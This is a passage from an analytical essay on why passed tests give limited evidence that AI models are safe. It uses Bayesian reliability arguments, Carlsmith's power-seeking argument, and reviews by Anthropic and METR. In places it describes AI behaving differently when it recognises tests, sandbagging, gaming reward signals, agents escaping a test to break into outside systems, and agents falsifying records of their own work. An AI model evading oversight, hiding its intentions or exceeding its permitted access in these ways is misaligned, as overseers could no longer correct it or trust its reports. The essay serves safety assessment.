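| So the expected harm is acceptable | The number of uses, the damage each kind of failure does, and the benefits of release |

It is much harder to show that the tests represent use than to document that the system passed them, because whether they represent use depends partly on how the system will be used in the future.

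Suppose the company sorts its test prompts into 50 categories, and the chat model passes every prompt. The company can truthfully report 100% test coverage, but that is coverage of its own list, which doesn't include email. If the people deciding on release take the figure for deployment coverage, they wrongly assume that the tests represent use, and everything they conclude from that is wrong too, even if their arithmetic is correct. The mistake is easy to overlook because the passes are real and the coverage figure is accurate.

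### How much 10,000 passes should change a developer's mind

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a fault triggered only by condition C, perhaps because one in ten of its earlier models had such a fault. A model with the fault fails whenever C occurs, and a model without it never fails. The new model then passes 10,000 independent tests.

Let s be the probability that a test meets C. A faulty model passes them all only if none of them meets C, which has probability (1 − s)^10,000. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the model has the fault is now

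P = 0.1 × (1 − s)^10,000 / [0.1 × (1 − s)^10,000 + 0.9].

| How often tests meet C | Chance that a faulty model passes all 10,000 | Chance of a fault after the passes | Passes needed to bring that chance down to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0045% | 5 in a million | 2,400 |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 9.9% | 2.4 million |
| Never | 100% | 10% | No number is enough |

If one test in 1,000 meets C, a faulty model would have failed about ten tests, so the passes almost rule out the fault. If no test meets C, the developer has learned nothing about the fault. Suppose that is the case, and that one query in 1,000 meets C in use. At a billion queries a day, there is still a 10% chance that the model will fail a million times a day. A developer who assumed that the tests represented use would have applied the rule of three and calculated an upper limit of 300,000 failures a day.

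Often the developer doesn't know which row applies. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the tests meet C one time in 1,000 and a 50% chance that they never do. After 10,000 passes, the chance of a fault is 5.3%, and it would still be 5.3% after 10 million. No number of passes would bring it below 1% unless the developer was at least 91% sure before testing that the tests could meet C. Beyond a certain point, then, the developer gains more by checking what the tests contain than by running more of them.

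The difference between the rows can reverse the decision. Suppose releasing the model would earn the company $10 million if the model has no fault and cost it $990 million if it has one. The release is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is below 1%. A company that believes one test in 1,000 met C will expect to earn almost the full $10 million. But if no test could have met C, the chance of a fault is still 10%, and the expected loss is $90 million.

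Under Bayes' theorem, we update the odds between two hypotheses by multiplying the odds by how many times more probable the results are under one hypothesis than under the other. If both hypotheses predict the same result for every tested case, that factor is one, so the odds do not change, however many cases are tested.

The two hypotheses can be about what a system is trying to do. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the example of an AI trained to reach the exit of a maze. If a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze, the AI could learn to look for the exit or to look for the arrow. Both versions would solve a million mazes of the same kind. A tester could distinguish them with one maze where the arrow is in the wrong place, but only if the tester thinks of moving the arrow.

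This result doesn't show that any particular model is dangerous. A developer with good reason to start with an estimate of one in a billion would also end with that estimate if no test met C.

### Where test evidence enters the argument about power-seeking AI

Carlsmith examines whether AI could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The argument concerns systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand their own strategic situation. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) reproduces the argument's main claims. One is that building such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they meet in use, will be much harder than building ones that sometimes do but still look attractive to deploy. Later claims are that some of this power-seeking will grow until it disempowers all of humanity, and that this would be an existential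 catastrophe.

Carlsmith accepts that developers have strong reasons not to deploy such a system, including lawsuits, lost sales and their own safety, and that they won't knowingly release a product that is obviously useless. House-cleaning robots that killed people's cats, for example, would be hard to sell. The main worry is therefore about systems that are useful and behave well in tests.

Testing removes systems that visibly misbehave. The rest include safe systems and systems whose "bad inputs", Carlsmith's term for inputs on which a system seeks power, did not come up in the tests. A system of the second kind may behave well on every test without deceiving anyone. After release it meets new inputs, gains new knowledge or gets opportunities it lacked in the laboratory. A developer could test it extensively, release it in good faith, and be wrong only about whether the tests represented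 how the system would be used.

A system might also pass deliberately, like the model that would seize control only if it expected to succeed. Carlsmith gives a crude precedent that involved no planning. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast some simulated organisms replicated. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating in the test and keep replicating outside it. When Ofria randomised the test's inputs to make it harder to recognise, they evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their replication, so some of them still escaped deletion.

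Ofria's test was part of the process that shaped the organisms, and tests can shape a model in the same way when developers fix whatever they reveal. Carlsmith notes that if developers penalise a model each time they catch it lying, they may teach it to tell only lies that they won't catch. Test results may then improve whether or not the model has become more honest. More capable systems should also make fewer detectable mistakes in general, so a decline in bad results from one model to the next is weaker evidence of progress than it seems.

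Mistaken confidence in tests is only one possible cause of disaster in this argument. Developers might also suspect that a system is misaligned and release it anyway, because a competitor is about to release its own or they expect to contain the damage. Carlsmith compares this to having engineered chimpanzees, cleverer than people, that could design a vaccine during a pandemic. Somebody would probably use the chimpanzees despite the risk. A system might also break out of its test environment before anyone decides to release it. More representative tests would do little to stop a developer who already knows the risk and accepts it.

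The limits of testing are also not enough on their own. They explain why a misaligned system might pass its tests, but the argument needs a separate reason to expect developers to build one. Carlsmith's main reason is that current training selects systems for how they behave and gives developers little direct control over their objectives, as in the maze. He says it is an open empirical question how often this produces the wrong objective. That question seems to be the crux, since somebody who thinks it almost never happens can accept everything above about tests and still not be very worried.

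### Is consistent good behaviour evidence of a general disposition?

The example of condition C treats success in one condition as no evidence about another, which looks too pessimistic. Suppose a model refuses dangerous requests in 20 very different settings, including several languages, role-play and computer code. If it had an independent, even chance of failing in each setting, it would pass all 20 only about once in a million times. If it had a general disposition to refuse, the result would be unsurprising, and we would expect it to refuse in a 21st setting too. By comparison, a fault confined to one untested condition looks like an arbitrary exception, and people rightly ignore such hypotheses in everyday life. On this view, the developer should not have started at 10%.

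This is a good argument against the patchwork, but other general dispositions predict the same 20 refusals. The model might refuse requests that are worded like the ones in its safety training, or behave well whenever somebody seems to be checking. Neither disposition is an arbitrary exception, and training rewards both as much as the intended one because it scores only what the model does in the training cases.

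The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which simple changes of wording, such as putting a harmful request in the past tense, got round a model's safety training. A person who understood why the request was harmful would be unlikely to be fooled by the change of tense. The report also describes a study of models that researchers had trained to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories. They still scored about as well as more reliable models on standard benchmarks, so nobody could have identified the less reliable models from those scores alone.

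Varying the tests helps when the competing explanations of the system's good results predict different behavior in some of them. If the arrow is always at the exit, testing a system in mazes of a thousand shapes and sizes doesn't show whether it is seeking the exit or the arrow. A developer who cites the variety of its tests as evidence of safety should therefore say which other dispositions could have produced the same results, and which of the tests would have exposed them. To test decisively for a disposition to behave well only while there is nothing to gain by misbehaving, the developer would have to offer the system real power, which nobody can do safely.

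The objection holds for many ordinary faults. If a model handles arithmetic correctly in 20 languages, it will probably do so in another similar language, and a developer can reasonably put the chance of a hidden fault there well below 10%. The objection is much less convincing when the suspected disposition would itself make the model behave well consistently in tests.

### Don't people also get trusted on finite evidence?

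One objection is that the argument about tests relies on too strict a standard of evidence. Examiners see only a small sample of what surgeons and pilots can do, not every possible operation or storm, before trusting them with strangers' lives. Parents may hire a babysitter after one conversation, and people cross a bridge on a windier day than any since it opened. If finite evidence could never justify trust in untested conditions, all of this trust would be irrational, yet most of it is plainly reasonable.

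Demanding certainty would be asking too much, because no human institution can reduce the chance of a serious failure to zero. A developer needs that chance to be low enough for what is at stake. But the comparison with a surgeon doesn't show that a system that passes its tests will rarely fail, because the exam is a small part of why people trust a surgeon. Everyone has a lifetime of experience of how people behave when no examiner is present, and hospitals have long records of what earlier surgeons with the same training went on to do. This background knowledge makes a bizarre hidden fault unlikely before the exam begins.

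People also trust each other within limits. Carlsmith's example is a contractor called Bob, who wants money for himself. His client pays him for the work but doesn't give him access to the company's bank account, and the law makes theft unattractive. This works without anyone having to establish that Bob would never steal. But it depends on Bob's abilities, because he would be harder to restrain if he were much better at hacking or avoiding detection.

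Human behaviour also changes with opportunity. Carlsmith observes that few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. An observer who had watched someone for twenty years without such a cheque on offer could easily conclude that they had little interest in money. How people behave under ordinary conditions therefore does not settle how they will behave under extraordinary ones, and societies limit the power of officials partly for this reason.

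Engineers understand the physics of bridges and design each part accordingly, so a bridge's record of calm days is only part of the evidence that it will survive a windy one. Nobody yet understands a large AI model in that way. But AI developers are gradually acquiring the kind of background knowledge of models that people have of each other. A company that has released ten similar models and watched them closely for years has some basis for estimating how often a model that passes its tests turns out badly. That estimate becomes less reliable if each new model can do things the earlier ones couldn't.

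### How evaluators now judge the evidence

Bengio and colleagues, whose report draws on more than 100 experts, call the mismatch between test results and practice the "evaluation gap", and identify three limitations of current tests. First, many benchmarks don't accurately measure the ability they are meant to, for example because a model can answer multiple-choice questions by using a shortcut. Second, good scores don't reliably predict behaviour in use. In one medical study covering more than 300,000 real interactions, models that did well on benchmarks still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses. Third, nobody can anticipate every way a general-purpose system might fail.

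They write that finding no risks through red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to look for weaknesses, does not imply that the risks are low. They also find no established way to check developers' decisions about how much risk to accept before release. Each company therefore relies largely on its own judgement for the final step, which is deciding whether a failure rate means an acceptable level of harm.

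In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They asked whether the evidence excluded a danger, which is a stricter standard than asking whether the tests had found one.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues in much more detail than a list of passed tests would. The company considers two kinds of misalignment it might have missed. It claims that severe "pervasive" misalignment is very unlikely, citing experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. For "context-dependent" misalignment, it claims only that the expected harm is low and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

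The distinction makes sense in terms of condition C. Misalignment that affected a model's behaviour nearly everywhere would have had many chances to show up in the tests, while misalignment confined to particular contexts might have had none. Anthropic says in the report's list of limitations that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

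METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers could not check the underlying evidence.

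Their agreement about the low risk therefore depends mainly on the last step of the reasoning. If a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, the expected harm can be low even when nobody knows how it would behave in untested conditions. This argument avoids having to find condition C, but it requires establishing an upper limit on what the model can do. Capability tests have a similar problem, since a model that fails at a task in a test might still succeed at it elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues report that in some experiments models have done worse in evaluations than they could have, which researchers call sandbagging.

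The upper limit of a model's capabilities is becoming harder to establish. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's evaluations, and METR could not put an upper bound on its capabilities from the tasks alone. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on the model's remaining mistakes, such as misreading subtle instructions, and on the trend from earlier models.

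In November, METR reviewed another part of the same Anthropic report, this time with extensive access to private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns the danger that AI systems will take over AI research and speed it up. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

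Once a model can cause a catastrophe, its developer can no longer cite limited capabilities as evidence of safety. The developer then needs evidence that the model would not cause a catastrophe in untested conditions, and METR found this kind of evidence inadequate in October.

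## Other grounds for confidence before and after release

Aircraft and medicines also reach the public after a limited number of tests, and most turn out to be acceptably safe, mainly because aircraft makers and drug regulators don't rely on tests alone. Engineers understand how metal bends and cracks, build wings to withstand more than the worst load they expect, and usually change a proven design a little at a time. Regulators keep watching for harm after release.

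Monitoring medicines after release matters a great deal because trials can miss rare harms. Suppose a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000. A trial of 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of including no such case, but the drug would seriously harm about 1,000 of the next ten million patients who take it. Doctors' reports can reveal the pattern, and the regulator can then add a warning or withdraw the drug. Airlines must similarly report severe incidents. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, note that accident rates have fallen throughout the decades this reporting system has operated.

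Littlewood and Strigini surveyed the equivalent evidence for software, including experience with similar products, a careful development process, redundancy and mathematical proof. They concluded that combining this evidence with test results supports stronger claims of reliability, but not claims as strong as one failure in a billion hours.

Safety margins transfer poorly to software. A beam that holds 20 tonnes will also hold 10, because strain grows smoothly with load. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this continuity between inputs and outputs. For example, a counter in the Boeing 787's generator software would have worked for 248 days and then failed a hundredth of a second later. For the same reason, a small change to a proven program can cause a large change in what it does.

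A careful development process is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. It surely prevents many faults, and Western aviation regulators accept it for software in place of a measured failure rate. But according to Bishop and colleagues, the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly.

### Restricting where a system may run

A developer can narrow the distribution and novelty gaps by restricting the system to tested conditions. A driverless crane in a closed factory encounters far fewer unexpected situations than a driverless car on public roads. The size gap remains, because a fault that occurs once in a million lifts is unlikely to appear in a thousand test lifts.

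Whoever defines the operating domain also has to know which conditions matter. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a program whose developer had deliberately avoided any dependence on GPS and assured the assessors that it had none. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. That developer would not have included GPS reception in the program's operating domain.

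Experience in one domain can raise confidence that a system is safe in another if there is reason to think the new domain is no harder. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through an example for driverless vehicles in which adverse scenarios are less common in the new domain (9% rather than 14%). After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new domain, the most cautious estimate gives 84% confidence that the vehicle is safe enough. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old domain raises that to 90%. Further experience in the old domain then adds little, because it can't remove the doubt about whether the two domains are alike.

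If a company restricted a chat model to sorting invoices into ten categories, the tests would represent the model's use much better. But people want a general-purpose model because it handles requests that nobody listed in advance.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Redundancy could reduce a system's failure rate far below what testing can establish directly, because the probabilities of independent failures multiply. Suppose three programs each fail on one input in 1,000, which a few thousand tests can establish, and the system follows the majority. If the programs fail independently, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a million. But if one input in 10,000 makes all three fail, the system fails more than 30 times as often. Identical copies, like Ariane 5's two inertial units, share every software fault, so developers have tried having separate teams write different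 programs to the same specification, which is called N-version programming.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions, and the researchers ran them on a million test inputs. Six versions never failed, and most of the others rarely did. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent. The programmers had worked separately, but some parts of the problem were hard for all of them.

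Most failures still affected only one version, so a vote among the versions would have corrected them. Redundancy would therefore have helped, but the experiment shows that developers can't calculate the system's failure rate by multiplying the versions' rates. They have to test the versions together to learn how often they fail together, and confirming a very low rate takes about as long as it would for a single program. Versions written to the same specification also share its omissions, so redundancy does little to protect against novel situations.

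Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports renewed interest in the method because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce. If the same model writes every version, the mistakes in them will probably be even more alike than those made by 27 people.

### Proofs and their assumptions

A formal proof shows by logic that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers, so the number and mix of tests no longer matter for that property. Proofs used to take experts years, but Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs in them that had gone unnoticed for years.

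A proof holds only for its model of the environment. For example, a proof based on Ariane 4's velocities would not have prevented Ariane 5's failure. New conditions can therefore undermine a proof as easily as they undermine a test, but writing a proof at least requires someone to state the assumption, so a reviewer can question it.

For a chat model, the harder problem is stating the property to prove, because nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer that a proof could use. Developers can more realistically prove things about the ordinary software around the model, for example that an agent can't write to files outside one folder. Such a limit can be useful because it holds however the model behaves, provided the agent has no other way to do damage outside the folder.

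### Examining a model's internals

Inspecting a model's computations could help developers anticipate its behavior in new conditions in a way that more tests cannot. If developers could tell from the model's activations that it behaves well only because it classifies the situation as a likely test, they could identify the problem before encountering the conditions that make it behave badly.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to translate activations into text and another to reconstruct the activations from that text. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the translations revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as an evaluation but its output didn't mention this. Other methods supported these findings. But the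 training rewards accurate reconstruction even if the text is untrue, so auditors can't rely on any single translation without other evidence.

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding models' mechanisms to work that should help safety within 6 to 18 months. Some of Anthropic's production monitors now rely on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Finding no problems with these tools therefore can't yet replace evidence about untested conditions.

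The team also has reason to move quickly, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Reading its written reasoning may therefore reveal less and less.

### Allowing for a mistaken safety argument

Every kind of evidence above can turn out to be wrong, as the safety arguments for the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant did. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show how much this possibility matters early on. Let p be the probability that the safety argument is right, q_L the failure rate it claims, and q_H the highest rate that is plausible if it is wrong. The chance of an accident on the next use is then at most

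p × q_L + (1 − p) × q_H.

Suppose developers claim a failure rate of one in a billion, are 99% confident in the claim, and think the rate could be one in 1,000 if they are mistaken. The formula gives about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed rate. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. Lowering the claimed rate to one in a trillion would hardly change the result, but raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9% would reduce the risk tenfold. The developers therefore gain more by looking for errors in their argument than by arguing for an even lower failure rate.

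Accident-free use gradually reduces doubt about a system's safety. If we start with 80% confidence that the accident rate is one in 100,000 uses, the worst-case estimate of that rate falls to one in 10,000 only after 1,000 accident-free uses.

### Releasing a system in stages

Developers often start with a few users and add more if nothing goes wrong. In their 2022 paper, Bishop and colleagues calculate how much further use a failure-free period can justify. Let P be the probability, judged beforehand, that the system has no fault that could cause the failure in this kind of use. If it does have such a fault, let q be its failure rate. After n uses without a failure, the chance that the next m uses also go well is

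R = [P + (1 − P) × (1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P + (1 − P) × (1 − q)^n].

Nobody knows q, so Bishop and colleagues use the value that makes R as low as possible. The worst case is an intermediate failure rate, because a fault with a high rate would probably have caused a failure already, and one with a very low rate probably won't cause one soon. They call this approach conservative Bayesian inference because the assessor states only P and the method assumes the worst about everything else.

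The company that connects its chat model to email uses a small program to check every outgoing message and block any recipient the user hasn't approved. The company is 82% confident that the program has no gap that users' tasks could expose. It then runs a million email tasks, and no message goes to the wrong person.

The worst case for the next million tasks is a gap that causes about one failure in 1.3 million tasks. A program with this gap has a 48% chance of completing the first million tasks without a failure, so the clean run reduces the chance that the gap exists from 18% to about 9.4%. If the gap exists, it has a 52% chance of causing a failure in the next million tasks. The overall risk is 9.4% × 52%, or about 5%, so the company can be at least 95% confident that the next million tasks will produce no failure. The earlier survival formula, which is for an observer with no useful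 prior knowledge, would have given only 50%.

More ambitious plans require more confidence at the start:

| Further use, compared with failure-free use so far | Initial confidence needed for a 95% chance of no failure | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 50% | 86% |
| Half | 72% | 93% |
| Equal | 82% | 96% |
| 3 times | 90% | 98% |
| 10 times | 93% | 99% |
| 100 times | 95% | 99% |

In the last row, the developer has to start out about as confident as it hopes to end up. Going straight from 10,000 tests to a billion queries a day multiplies use by a hundred thousand, so the tests would add almost nothing to its confidence. Bishop and colleagues cite a related result, in which an assessor who was already 90% confident that driverless cars were 100 times safer than required would need 69 million miles without a death rather than 275 million.

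The permitted period also runs out sooner when the number of users is growing. If a manufacturer adds cars at a constant rate and can justify three times as much further driving as it has recorded, the cars will cover that distance in the same time as they have already been on the road, whereas a fleet of constant size would take three times as long.

The method requires that the system and the way people use it stay the same, unless the developer can show that a change made things no worse. A fleet that has driven only in summer can't supply evidence about winter. A single failure removes all the confidence, which is sensible for a rare catastrophe but not for a car that will inevitably have some accidents over billions of miles. The developer also has to justify the initial confidence. Bishop and colleagues think this might be possible for a simple safety subsystem, but they don't expect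 substantial confidence that a car driving itself on public roads has no faults. The case for a chat model as a whole looks weaker still. The company's 82% figure was plausible only because it concerned a small program with one job.

The calculation also assumes that uses are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) considers assessors who doubt this and always draw the most cautious conclusion consistent with their beliefs. As failure-free tests accumulate, their confidence in the system rises and then falls towards zero. It falls because even a good system with a tiny failure rate should fail eventually, so an extremely long failure-free run starts to look more like a bad system whose tests keep repeating the same result. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds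 that failure-free tests can't undermine confidence in this way if the system might have no faults. Its example is a simple reactor protection system that the assessor is initially 70% sure is fault-free.

A talk described on the blog Safe Autonomy objects that this kind of staged testing exposes other road users to undue risk, even when the developer argues that the vehicle is probably perfect. The objection is strongest for the first stage, because before any use the 5% in the email example doesn't apply and the risk in the first million tasks could be as high as 18%. Test results can lower that risk only if the tests resemble use. The talk proposes deciding when to expand testing by the strength of the safety case instead of the mileage. The proposal seems compatible with the Bayesian method, since P has to come from a safety case, but it rules out putting a vehicle on public roads first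 and relying on its record there to show that it is safe.

### When monitoring and rollback work

Staged release limits harm only if somebody notices the failures. Suppose the email company allows a million tasks on the first day and then doubles the running total every day. It will reach a billion tasks a day on the twelfth day. If misdirected messages take a month to be discovered, the company will be at full scale before it knows whether it misdirected any on the first day. Ladkin and Littlewood require perfect detection of failures for any statistical argument from past use.

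Detection can fail for reasons as ordinary as a monitor not running. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said that its monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, reasonably takes this as a case for monitoring rather than evidence against it. But he also cites METR's findings that the agents researched how to alter the records of their own work, and that about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful small-scale falsifications. Monitoring may also be getting harder in general. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the UK institute's tests before release, several of the properties that make AI systems possible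 to monitor are weakening.

The system must also remain correctable. OpenAI could begin withdrawing its sycophantic update within three days because it controlled every copy and still had the previous version. The Army had corrected Patriot's software before the attack on Dhahran, but the correction had not reached the battery there. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them from people who have downloaded them, and a system that resists being switched off may not be correctable at all. Finding a fault also doesn't guarantee a good repair. Bishop and colleagues warn that repeated repairs to a machine-learning system might make its failure rate rise and fall without lasting improvement.

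Finally, the early failures have to be survivable. Suppose a fault causes one failure in a million uses, and the developer takes a day to notice it and switch the system off. If everyone has access from the start and the system is used a billion times that day, there will be about 1,000 failures. If the first day is limited to a million uses, there will be about one. Starting small prevents almost all of the failures, but the first can still happen.

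That is an excellent result when the failure is a misdirected email. But if a single failure puts a dangerous pathogen into circulation or a system permanently beyond human control, the damage is irreversible, and anything learned from it comes too late to prevent it. A gradual release is just as likely as an immediate one to reach that failure over the same total number of uses, but it takes longer, which helps if developers use the time to find the fault in some other way.

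The Bayesian method doesn't avoid this problem. When the permitted risk is small, a failure-free period reduces the worst-case risk over an equal further period to about a quarter of the initial doubt. To keep the risk of catastrophe in that further period below one in a million, the developer must therefore start with a doubt of no more than about four in a million, and the method doesn't supply that confidence. Near misses can give an earlier warning if milder failures precede the catastrophe, as when a car repeatedly brakes too late without hitting anyone. A model that attempts a catastrophic action only when it predicts success would produce no such near misses.
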